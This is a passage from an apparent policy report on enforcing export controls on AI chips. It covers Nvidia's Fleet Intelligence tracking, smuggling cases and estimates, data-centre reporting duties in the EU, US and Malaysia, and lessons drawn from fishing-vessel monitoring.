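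The more likely explanation is that Commerce had stopped using the list. It had added nobody since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), while the administration was also relaxing some limits on chip sales to China. For about 13 months, the chance that detection would lead to this sanction (part of q in the deterrence formula) was therefore zero.

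The listing makes it hard for Megaspeed to obtain American technology, but it doesn't take away chips the company already has. Megaspeed says it complies with US export controls.

### The rack in Shanghai

On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that a data centre in Shanghai held a Gigabyte-made system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three days later, Gigabyte said it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. The equipment included a GB300 NVL72, which fills a whole rack. Jensen Huang had said its size and weight would make it difficult to smuggle, according to *Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China*.

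Bloomberg found the serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. A Shanghai company had pledged the rack as security for a bank loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million), according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China*. Reuters separately found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million in AI equipment to raise money. China doesn't forbid owning the chips, so these borrowers had little reason to hide them from a bank, though future borrowers may be more discreet after this coverage.

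The loan looks too large for the rack. It comes to about $194,000 a chip, roughly six times the price implied by the Supermicro case. Either the bank had other security or someone greatly overvalued the rack.

No outside inspector has publicly confirmed that the rack is in Shanghai. A serial number in a loan document is weaker evidence than a signed reply from the chip, because a borrower could invent collateral or copy a label. Invention is less likely here because Gigabyte matched the number to equipment that went to Malaysia. The match does not show who moved the equipment, and Bloomberg did not establish that Megaspeed had diverted it.

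Gigabyte had required the customer to promise in writing not to divert its products. It said it would stop shipments immediately if it found that the customer had broken the agreement, but it believed it had sent the customer more small shipments after the rack. Newsbricks adds that the customer is not among the seven companies BIS had just blacklisted. Gigabyte had not heard from American officials by 30 November, only three days after the story appeared.

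Gigabyte used its sales records to trace the rack in at most three days. A registry of serial numbers could let investigators trace a rack in minutes, but only after someone finds a serial number, which in this case took luck and patient reporting.

### How many chips are smuggled

All three cases took place under the same American penalties, and there is no public evidence that any of the servers ran Fleet Intelligence, so the cases can't show how tracking with penalties compares with tracking without them. In each case, somebody also made a mistake, for instance by swapping labels in front of a camera or listing serial numbers in a loan file. Smugglers who moved a few servers at a time and kept quiet would not appear among these cases.

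Anyone estimating the total has to allow for those missing cases. CNAS (2025) used public reports to estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Epoch AI's later estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents covers all smuggling up to the end of 2025 and counts computing power, so one Blackwell chip counts as more than one H100. Comparing it with the earlier figure therefore can't show how fast smuggling grew. Much of Epoch AI's range comes from uncertainty about what share of diversion is detected. If the share is 25%, its median guess, the total is four times the known amount. At 10% the total would be ten times the known amount, and at 80% it would be 1.25 times.

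The Financial Times made a narrower estimate, of the value of advanced processors that reached China in the three months after export rules tightened. The Next Web reports the figure as about $1 billion, or some 32,000 chips at $31,000 each. Those months appear to be the spring and early summer of 2025, when prosecutors say Company-1 alone diverted $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks. If both figures are right, one buyer accounted for about half of the trade. It seems at least as likely that the newspaper missed much of the trade, as any count of identifiable deals will.

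These estimates show that smuggling is a large business, but they are too imprecise to show whether a new rule has reduced it. If smuggling fell by a third in 2027, both ranges would be too wide to reveal the change. Measuring the effect of a tracking programme would require something closer to a random sample of chips, such as the return requests that Avellar proposes.

### How many inspectors BIS has

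According to published counts from 2024 and 2025, BIS had around a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered Southeast Asia and Australia. These officers carry out many of the agency's end-use checks, which cover machine tools and aircraft parts as well as chips. If one officer made two visits a week for 50 weeks, the region would get 100 visits a year.

Congress raised the BIS budget by 23% for 2026 and set some of the money aside for semiconductor enforcement, according to The Next Web. If the number of officers grew in proportion, it would rise from a dozen to about 15. BIS can also send staff from the United States for individual visits.

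More visits would help only if they were harder to cheat. The alleged preparations for the December 2025 check depended on knowing that an inspector was coming, and an inspector with little time may look only at boxes and labels. The inspector could instead get a signed reply from a running server, but that takes an hour or two, a power supply and some technical help, which one officer covering a dozen countries may not have.

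Nvidia also inspects customers' sites and says it will keep doing so after delivery. Its staff can probably reach more warehouses than BIS can. But Megaspeed could refuse to let them inspect some of its boxes and lose only Nvidia as a supplier. A company that obstructs a US government check also risks being put on the Unverified List.

### From free software to a requirement

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as free, optional software. According to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), the company promoted three uses for it in a May 2026 blog post, none of which was catching smugglers.

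In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported a condition for partner status. A cloud company could refuse it but would lose preferential access to chips. The requirement of 30 November applies to foreign neoclouds whether or not they want to be partners.

Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It hasn't published the total number in use, but the research firm TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped about 3.76 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. The number covered is equivalent to less than 3% of that year's shipments, and a smaller share of everything shipped since. The alleged Supermicro scheme involved roughly 80,000 chips, nearly as many as the programme tracks.

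Most companies that enrolled before November did so by choice, and smugglers had no reason to enrol. Even if all 100,000 GPUs in the programme are where they should be, that is little evidence that the rest are.

The new requirement should increase coverage, but it applies only to "neoclouds", which excludes many other buyers. It would cover Megaspeed but might not cover Company-1, if that company bought servers as a trading firm or for its own use. Gigabyte hasn't said what kind of business its Malaysian customer runs, so it's unclear whether that customer would be covered. A smuggler could also try to avoid the requirement by presenting its next shell company as a telecoms firm or a university contractor.

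Fleet Intelligence also can't run on a server that is still in its box, and servers can stay boxed for months, as Huang told the Senate. Without a deadline for enrolling each server after delivery, a buyer could promise to install the software and send the boxes to China in the meantime. Nvidia could set such a deadline fairly easily because it knows roughly when its chips leave for the server makers.

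Some honest companies will enrol for commercial reasons. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company might help customers get approval for GPUs "by promising to implement" the software. He also worried that the new export rules would slow business with customers who had already passed background checks. If his company enrolled in the hope of faster approval, that would not show that monitoring works without consequences. Approval based on a promise to install the software also does not show where the servers will be a year later.

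### What Nvidia can do to a customer that refuses

Nvidia has not said what will happen to a neocloud that refuses to enrol, or that enrols and then stops reporting. The strongest response it is known to have used is the no-sale list, which seriously harms a cloud company only if it also stops indirect sales.

Most customers buy from server makers, and Huang told senators that smuggled chips turn up with "our customers' customers' customer". Nvidia therefore needs Gigabyte, Supermicro and their competitors to refuse the same buyers. It has some leverage over them because they can't build these servers without its chips. In November it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia as the American rules tightened. If it can halt deliveries to four countries, it can presumably halt them to one company, though that company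 may later find a reseller that doesn't check its buyers.

Nvidia's willingness to refuse a customer depends partly on how scarce its chips are. It loses very little when other buyers are waiting, because it can offer them the refused customer's allocation. Once supply catches up with demand, Nvidia loses a sale each time it refuses a customer, and may lose that customer permanently to a rival chip maker.

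Learning more about customers can also make some sales illegal, because a supplier that knows a chip is probably going to China can't lawfully ship it. Nvidia avoids some of that knowledge as long as customers don't share their locations with it by default. There are innocent reasons for this design, such as customers' privacy, but a company that wanted to catch smugglers would ask to see the locations, and Nvidia could make sharing them a condition of sale.

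### What Huang told the Senate

Huang said in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." ABP Live's *'Regretfully, I Do Believe'* reports that he blamed "leakages" along a vast and complicated supply chain.

Huang (2026) said in his written statement, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that Nvidia had developed Fleet Intelligence to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that "no company alone can stop smuggling". He believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. Because this claim is about what Nvidia believed, it matters how thoroughly the company checked its customers.

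Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of lying. She said he had denied there was evidence of smuggling when it was already front-page news, and had claimed to have counted every one of Megaspeed's chips (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Nobody has proved that he lied. But if Megaspeed kept Nvidia's staff away from some of the boxes, they can't have counted everything when they visited.

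Huang's admission was still useful because the industry has long argued that smuggling is too rare or too poorly documented to justify tracking, and its leading company can't easily keep saying so. Nvidia now also supports legislation to confirm the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access. Huang's point that one company can't solve the problem is fair, but it is easier to accept from a company that has done what it can alone.

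### Who checks Nvidia

Until recently, it was unclear within Nvidia who was responsible for export compliance. When House members questioned Huang, he portrayed his general counsel, Tim Teter, as the person in charge. Teter told them the next day that he wasn't, The Korea Times reported.

By then Nvidia had a new board committee on national security and export controls. It had also created the post of chief compliance officer and was still considering outside candidates for it on 30 November. That officer will report to both chief executive Jensen Huang and the board. The chief security officer and a new vice president for global intelligence will report to Huang.

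The compliance officer's second reporting line matters because Jensen Huang had a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who had run Megaspeed, and did not tell the board or the government. When Singapore detained her, she called him, and he then spoke to Teter. Jensen Huang testified that he believed Teter had contacted the Commerce Department for information. There is no public evidence that the call changed the investigation, but a compliance officer who answered only to Jensen Huang would have found it hard to cut off Megaspeed as a customer.

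Outside the company, the Justice Department has the strongest powers. An unnamed source in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) said the department had sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible chip smuggling, but that investigators did not regard the company as a target. The Commerce Department regulates Nvidia's exports, but Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's investigation of Megaspeed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to answer senators' questions behind closed doors on 17 December.

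None of them routinely checks the tracking programme. The figure of 100,000 GPUs comes from Nvidia, which hasn't promised to publish how many neoclouds have enrolled, refused or been cut off. The Malaysian trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its GPUs. Giving him and BIS those names and a list of the customers that stop reporting would take Nvidia little effort, and would let someone other than the seller decide what to do about those customers.

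## Reporting duties for data centres and computing clusters

A government that can't track every AI chip can try to monitor the clusters instead. One building may hold several thousand chips, with one operator and one electricity contract, and a building is much harder to move than individual chips.

### Ways to monitor a cluster

None of these methods needs a chip to answer a signal.

| Method | What it reveals | What it misses |
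|---|---|---|
| Registration | Where a site is and who runs it | Unregistered sites, and whatever happens inside |
| Power records | Roughly how much equipment is running | The type and number of chips, and who uses them |
| Satellite images | New buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Small clusters, and the identity of users |
| Purchase records | Which chips a company bought, and how many | Later resales and smuggled chips |
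| Cloud customer checks | Who rents the computing power | Whoever is behind a front company |

A data centre can't easily hide its electricity use from its supplier, but electricity use is a poor way to count chips. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, and that neither necessarily uses its full rating. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 H100s, which at full power would use 7 megawatts (MW), not counting the rest of the servers. If the chips seem to be using 3.5 MW, half of them may have been smuggled to China, or all of them may be in place and running at half power. A reading near zero six months after delivery would be stronger evidence that chips are missing, though a smuggler could run old equipment to raise the reading.

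Epoch AI uses satellite images to estimate the size of the largest AI data centres. It counts the cooling units around a building, uses their fans to estimate how much heat they can remove, and from that estimates how much power the site can use. It also consults building permits and company announcements. When Epoch AI launched its database of these data centres in November 2025, it estimated that they held about 15% of the AI computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide. The method works best on huge sites built for AI. It can show that a building has enough cooling for 100,000 chips, but not whether the chips have arrived or who is renting them.

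Purchase records fill some of that gap. The monthly reports on exempt shipments to American-owned companies must give each product's computing power and quantity, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS can therefore add up the computing power such a company has bought in a country and ask for an explanation if its data centre there uses too little electricity for that total.

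Customer checks are the only method in the table that can identify users, and they are hardest in colocation data centres, where the operator supplies space, power and cooling for its customers' servers. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a YTL data centre in Johor. YTL denied helping to transfer chips to Chinese customers and said it provided only the facilities. If the New York Times report was right, YTL could have checked its customer thoroughly and found only Speedmatrix.

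### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

BIS measures computing power in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second:

989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

Dividing the November 2026 rule's limit by this figure gives the number of H100s it allows:

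12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

The limit is therefore between 757 and 758 H100s. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that 95 eight-chip servers would exceed it, as would 223 of the newer B300 chips. It would take four of Nvidia's latest 72-chip racks to exceed the limit. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, the number of chips it allows will keep falling as chips get faster.

Ninety-five servers using about 10 kilowatts each need roughly 1 megawatt. They would fit in one corner of a large data centre, where neither a satellite image nor the building's electricity bill would reveal them, so enforcing the limit depends mostly on checks on customers.

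The BIS limit applies to how much computing power a company can use at once, so a customer could stay under it and still train a large model by taking longer. For example, a cluster of 757 H100s, just under the limit, would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations if it ran for a year at 40% of its peak speed. That is close to the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risks.

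A company might try to stay under the limit by splitting its work across several sites. For example, a Chinese company that wants 3,000 H100s could rent 750 at each of four sites. Each site would provide 11,874,000 TPP, just under the limit, but together they would provide almost four times the limit. To address this, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital, so the sites needn't be close together. If one cloud company runs all four sites as a single pool, BIS counts them as one.

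The answer works less well if the four sites belong to unrelated companies. Each company would see its own 750 chips and might never learn about the other 2,250. The customer could distribute the work itself, and it isn't clear whether the sites would then count as linked. Splitting the work this way would be awkward for training one large model, which needs fast connections between chips, but quite practical for running many copies of a finished one.

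Splitting the order between several customers should not help if they all visibly belong to Chinese groups, since the limit appears to cover all such companies at a site together. A front company with no visible Chinese owner is harder to catch. BIS expects data centres to look for indirect ownership, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators and suppliers the information they need. A shared register of large rentals would help with both problems if cloud companies reported to it.

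### How many data centres reported to the EU

The EU's energy rules provide some evidence on whether they would. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use each year. That is enough power for about 400 H100s, so the duty covers clusters as small as roughly half the BIS limit. The first reports were due on 15 September 2024 and the second on 15 May 2025. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data centre association, explains that the first deadline applied even in countries that had not yet written the duty into national law.

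*Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by consultants for the European Commission, found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35%, reported in the first round. The share was 73% in Germany, 50% in France, 44% in the Netherlands and 15% in Ireland. Six countries, including Czechia and Romania, supplied no usable reports.

These percentages are rough because no country could say how many data centres it had. The consultants started from a commercial directory that operators join voluntarily. Elsewhere, the study puts the German total at 529 instead of 456, which would lower Germany's share to 63%. The estimated 2,199 sites also include an unknown number too small to have to report, while 101 of the 770 reports came from sites under 500 kilowatts. Only 608 reports came from sites known to be above the threshold. If a third of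 the 2,199 sites were exempt, those 608 would be 41% of the sites required to report. The true compliance rate could be well above or below 35%.

Many of the reports were also wrong. The consultants considered the figures from about 77% of reporting sites reliable. Some sites reported equipment running at full load for more than 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the study, said others reported that their computers used more electricity than the whole building. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* quotes him as calling for a system that flags such errors immediately. If 35% of the estimated sites responded and 77% of those responses are usable, the Commission has reliable figures for about 27% of the estimated sites.

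The clearest evidence on the second round comes from the Netherlands, which published its data first and in the most detail. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counts 104 Dutch reports, up from 80 the year before. Estimates of the number of Dutch data centres range from 160 to 289, so between 36% and 65% of them filed a report. But 27% of the reporting sites, which account for 48% of the reported floor space, left out their energy use, the main thing the EU wanted to know.

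### Why reports were missing or incomplete

The Commission's study attributes the gaps to late or missing national systems, technical problems in the first round of reporting, operators that had never measured some of the figures, and colocation companies that don't control their customers' data. It doesn't list weak sanctions as a reason, though they are a plausible cause.

The first of these explains the countries with no reports. None of Czechia's estimated 50 data centres reported, most likely because the national authorities hadn't set up a working reporting system. Fining the operators would have achieved little until that system worked. Ireland also struggled to build its system. In the first round, some operators could also lawfully leave out figures they had no means of collecting in 2023, according to Uptime Institute.

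Colocation only partly explains the missing data. Hinterholzer said that it mainly affects data about the computers inside, while total electricity and water use is easier to obtain. Among sites that reported in the first round, 96% gave a valid figure even for the energy used by their computing equipment. The figures most often missing were more obscure ones, such as the temperature of waste heat. Colocation companies that couldn't get the data may not have reported at all, but most of them could still have sent their total electricity use from their bill.

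Secrecy matters more for the largest companies. Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*, citing the Dutch newspaper NRC, reports that 27 Dutch data centres, all but three of them American-owned, left crucial fields blank. Google and Microsoft know how much electricity they buy, but both cited business confidentiality. The Dutch agency that collects the reports confirmed that companies did not have to provide commercially sensitive information in 2024. At least some of the blanks may therefore have been lawful. If so, a bigger fine would not have prevented them.

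Schmidt and Joyner (2026) found in *How Big Tech Lobbied the EU to Hide Data Centers' Environmental Toll* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had each proposed the same article making all information on individual data centres confidential, and that the Commission added it almost word for word. The article requires the Commission and national governments to keep the data secret once they receive it. It doesn't obviously entitle a company to withhold figures from the regulator, though companies that expected a leak or a freedom-of-information request had a reason to read it that way.

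Secrecy could also encourage reporting. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that worries about confidentiality compromised the second round, which suggests that some operators would have told the government more if they had trusted it to keep their data confidential. A chip registry would face the same choice. BIS needs to know who rents a cluster, but it doesn't need to publish that information. The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the regulator is doing its job. Several legal scholars also told Schmidt and Joyner that the EU clause may violate a treaty on access to environmental information.

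The remaining possible explanation is weak sanctions. The directive lets each country set its own penalties. German law provides for fines of up to €100,000 for some breaches of its energy efficiency act, while NRC reported that the Dutch government had no legal means to demand the missing figures. Germany's share was higher, as deterrence theory would predict, but Germany also had its own national reporting law and a lower threshold, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to fines.

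Of the 160 Dutch sites counted by NRC, 77 filed reports with all crucial fields completed, 27 left some of those fields blank, and 56 sent nothing. Reports rose from 80 in the first round to 104 in the second without any new penalty, which suggests that unfamiliarity with the rules caused some of the first-round gap. Confidentiality explains many of the blank fields. The 56 remaining sites had still sent nothing after the second deadline, when the rules were more than a year old. Some may have been exempt or badly confused, but weak sanctions most plausibly mattered in this group. A reminder followed by a small fine would be a cheap way to test whether they did.

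The government could also get electricity figures without going through the operators. Fieke Jansen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told NRC that the Dutch grid companies could supply them if the government asked, but that the political will was missing. A regulator with a second source can spot a false report or fill in a missing one without penalising anybody.

### The AI Act's year without fines

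The EU's AI Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, a year before the Commission could fine them for breaches. From 2 August 2025, developers had to document how they trained their models, including the computing power and energy used, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models were trained with more than 10²⁵ operations also had to notify the Commission, assess the models' risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

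Most large Western developers chose to cooperate, at least formally. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice describing one way to comply. About two dozen companies had signed it by the time the duties began, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The large Chinese developers were not on the first list of signatories. Companies could legally refuse to sign, but the Act still applied to them.

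Signing is weak evidence that a company kept its promises. The detailed reports go to the Commission in confidence. Outsiders can look for the public summaries of training data, but a missing summary may not be a breach, because models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also said that in the first year it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith and help them improve.

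The year is therefore weak evidence that companies will report without penalties. Every developer knew when fines would become possible, and a company that hoped to sell in Europe for years had good reason to be on friendly terms with the regulator by then. This is close to Harrington's account, in which firms comply today because of how the regulator will treat them later. A better test would be a duty with no planned fines, applied to companies the public wouldn't recognise.

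### Two American reporting schemes that ended early

The United States briefly had a reporting duty specifically for clusters. In an executive order of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Commerce Department to require companies to report any large cluster they acquired, including its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own threshold, the duty applied to clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, about the speed of 100,000 H100s doing 16-bit calculations. This threshold was more than 130 times the present BIS limit. The order counted only machines in a single data centre, so a company with 60,000 chips in each of two neighbouring buildings could have stayed below the threshold.

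The order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which anyone who wilfully withholds required information risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. The fine would be trivial for a company that could afford 100,000 H100s, though the prison term might have worried its executives. BIS ran a pilot survey in 2024 and, in September that year, proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

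There is no public count of how many companies owed reports or filed them, so the order provides almost no evidence about compliance. It does show that a reporting duty is fragile when it rests on one president's order. A company that expected the next president to cancel the duty had little reason to build a reporting system for it.

A survey of cryptocurrency miners failed even faster, for a different reason. In January 2024 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, ordered commercial miners to report their electricity use every month for six months. The EIA had only a rough estimate that mining used between 0.6% and 2.3% of the country's electricity. Miners that didn't respond risked fines of more than $10,000 a day.

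The EIA had used an emergency procedure to skip the usual public comment period for the survey, arguing that a rising bitcoin price and cold weather could strain the power grid. Riot Platforms, a mining company, and the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, sued in February. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey after finding that the plaintiffs would probably win. Within about a week, the EIA agreed to abandon the survey and destroy the data it had already received.

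The miners' survey carried much stronger penalties than the Dutch energy reports but produced less information. It was open to a procedural challenge, which a few months of public comment would probably have prevented. A similar challenge to the November 2026 BIS rule would be harder to win, because export controls are exempt from many of the usual procedures.

### Malaysia's plan

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the country would require data centres by law to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know where each site is and who operates it. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports Johari as saying that some parties had rented space in local data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them. Malaysia had approved 117 data centre projects,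 of which 55 were operating.

The government narrowed the plan within two weeks. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that data centres will have to declare only GPUs subject to American export controls. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data centre bill before parliament in 2027. Until then, the trade ministry has little information to work from, and operators had given it no details about their customers in China. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, called this understandable, because no law had required operators to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements with them. He wanted operators to have a secure, confidential way to report, and the European experience also suggests that they need one.

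Comparing imports with electricity use would catch a company that imported 10,000 chips and used almost no power, but probably not one that shipped out every tenth server. Tom's Hardware noted that Johari had not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors. Without serial numbers, a company that had sent its licensed chips to China could replace them with others before an inspection, and the count would still be right.

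Johari also plans to charge data centres for electricity capacity that they reserve but don't use. If a site reserves 100 MW and uses 50, it will pay for all 100. The main purpose is to stop companies from hoarding grid capacity, but the charge would also make a fake data centre more expensive to maintain. It would not affect a smuggler who forged a lease, as prosecutors say happened in the Supermicro case, because he would not have reserved any power.

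The Digital Minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised "appropriate action" against violations. For the new duty to work, this will have to include a consequence for operators that file nothing. Malaysia may not need large fines. Its data centres now depend on American licences for new chips, and BIS considers how well the host country cooperates when it reviews licence applications. If Malaysia gave BIS a list of operators with overdue reports, BIS could hold back their next shipments until they filed.

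## Fishing vessel tracking with and without enforcement

Fishing boats resemble smuggled servers more closely than data centres do. They move, they can earn more in areas where they are banned from fishing, and their crews can switch off at least one of their trackers. Governments have tracked some fishing boats by satellite for about three decades. The consequences of breaking the rules vary by country and can range from a letter to the loss of the boat.

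### Two kinds of tracker

A vessel monitoring system (VMS) is a satellite unit that reports a fishing vessel's identity, position, course and speed to its own government. In the EU it normally reports at least every two hours. The data are confidential, so rival captains can't see them, and often the country whose waters the vessel is fishing in can't either.

The automatic identification system (AIS) exists to prevent collisions. A radio on the ship broadcasts its identity and position every few seconds to any receiver, including those on satellites. Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit, collects these signals and publishes maps of where vessels fish.

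Neither system covers every boat. International rules require AIS on large ships but leave fishing vessels mostly to national governments, and the EU requires it on those longer than 15 metres. When the European Court of Auditors audited Spain, France, Italy and Scotland for *EU fisheries controls* (2017), the threshold for VMS was 12 metres. Governments could exempt vessels under 15 metres that stayed in national waters or never spent more than 24 hours at sea. As a result, 89% of the EU's 84,280 fishing vessels had no VMS at the end of 2015, nearly all of them lawfully. Among licensed vessels over 15 metres, which governments could not exempt, 2% lacked it. The European Commission knew about these vessels but had not fixed the problem by the time of the audit.

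The rules for when a unit stops transmitting also differ. A captain may switch off AIS if broadcasting would put the ship in danger, for instance near pirates, but VMS has to stay on. If a VMS unit fails at sea, EU rules require the captain to send positions by other means every four hours, and the vessel can't leave port again until the unit works. Officials don't have to establish why it failed, and they can enforce the rule because vessels have to return to port.

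### From a position to a prosecution

When a trawler's vessel monitoring system (VMS) places it inside a closed area, someone first has to notice. The auditors found that Italy's system, unlike those of the other three countries, produced no automatic alert when a vessel entered a restricted area.

Officials then have to show that the trawler was fishing and not passing through. Speed is a useful clue because trawlers slow down to tow their nets. Spain counts any day on which one of its vessels drops below five knots as a day of fishing. Low speed is good enough evidence for managing a fishery or sending a patrol boat, but in court the captain could say that he slowed down because of engine trouble.

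The next step is to look up the vessel and its owner in the register, which may be wrong. The auditors found discrepancies in 45% of the French entries they tested. In 60% of the Scottish cases, the capacity in the fleet register didn't match the registration documents. When Spanish inspectors physically tested 15 engines, seven were more powerful than their owners had declared. Even a perfectly accurate tracker would not have revealed these errors, so a chip registry will need the same kind of physical spot checks.

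A vessel's position proves very little about an alleged offence involving its catch. *Independent Review of MPI/MFish Prosecution Decisions* (Heron, 2016) explains why it is hard to prosecute fishermen in New Zealand for illegally throwing fish back. Prosecutors must prove who returned which fish to the sea, and sometimes that the fish was above the minimum legal size. Even with good video, the species and length can be uncertain.

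Finally, an official has to decide that the case is worth bringing. In several of the examples below, officials already had the evidence but did not bring a case.

### Counting vessels that don't broadcast

Radar satellites can find a ship even if its crew is trying to hide it. They send out pulses and record the echoes, day or night and through cloud. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) used radar images from 2017 to 2021. The images covered about 15% of the ocean, where more than three-quarters of industrial activity takes place.

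Neural networks detected the vessels, estimated their lengths and classified them, with more than 90% accuracy, as fishing or non-fishing. The researchers then compared the detections with 53 billion AIS positions and labelled a vessel "not publicly tracked" if no broadcast matched it.

Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing fell into this class, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessel activity, such as transport. Asia accounted for about 70% of the fishing vessels detected. Europe and Asia had seemed to fish about equally in AIS data alone, so a map of only the vessels that report was misleading about the whole industry.

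A fishing vessel can be among the roughly three-quarters that aren't publicly tracked without breaking the law. As ESA's *Sentinel-1 and AI reveal 75% of fishing vessels not tracked* (2024) notes, the law doesn't require every boat to broadcast. Some untracked boats do broadcast, but from places where satellites receive AIS poorly or where the government restricts data from receivers on shore. Others carry VMS, so their own authorities can see them. The study found more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week in Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. But parts of that park are open to trawlers, and Queensland requires commercial fishing boats to carry tracking units whose data the public can't see.

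The method also misses most boats shorter than 15 metres. It detected more than 70% of vessels 25 metres long and more than 90% of those 50 metres or longer.

In some places the pattern looks suspicious. From 2017 to 2019 the waters west of the Korean Peninsula had the densest fishing in the world, at about 40 vessels per 1,000 square kilometres. Earlier maps had shown almost none of it. Fishing there peaked every May, when China closed its own waters to fishing, and fell by 85% when North Korea shut its borders during the pandemic. The obvious explanation is that boats moved to North Korean waters when they couldn't fish at home, and most stopped when North Korea physically kept them out.

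*Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* searched almost 1.2 million square kilometres of the Pacific and Indian oceans for vessels that fish with long lines of hooks, and found no hidden fleet. Vessels that weren't broadcasting their positions were in much the same places as those that were, and there was almost no longline activity in the waters of French Polynesia or Kiribati. A high share of untracked vessels in one region is therefore a poor guide to the share in another.

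### Trackers that go silent

A vessel that never broadcasts is a different problem from one that stops. Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, studied the second kind, using AIS messages from 2017 to 2019. Signals drop out for many innocent reasons, so the researchers discarded most gaps and kept only those that met four conditions:

1. The vessel was more than 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded waters where signals interfere with each other.
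2. Satellites normally received more than ten positions a day from vessels in that area.
3. The gap lasted at least 12 hours.
4. The vessel had been transmitting often in the 12 hours before it went silent, with at least 14 messages.

That left 55,368 suspected switch-offs, which hid between 3% and 6% of the time that fishing vessels spent in these waters. When the researchers tested the method on known cases, about 86% of the gaps it flagged were deliberate. If the same rate held for the whole set, about 7,800 of the gaps were not deliberate.

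In theory, if vessels can switch off their trackers without penalty, switch-offs should cluster where the illegal gain is largest. The data partly support this. The best predictor of a switch-off was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships waiting to take on catch. Transferring catch at sea, called transshipment, can help a crew sell illegal fish without visiting a port. Switch-offs also peaked about 200 nautical miles from shore, the outer limit of most exclusive economic zones (the waters where a coastal country controls fishing). More than 96% of the switch-offs next to such a zone were next to a foreign one, and nearly half were next to Argentina's.

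Other results fit the theory less well. Tuna vessels switched off their tracking signals near places with many pirate attacks. Trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the locations from competitors. A preliminary check also found no link between switch-offs and areas closed to all fishing, where poachers would seem to have the most to hide.

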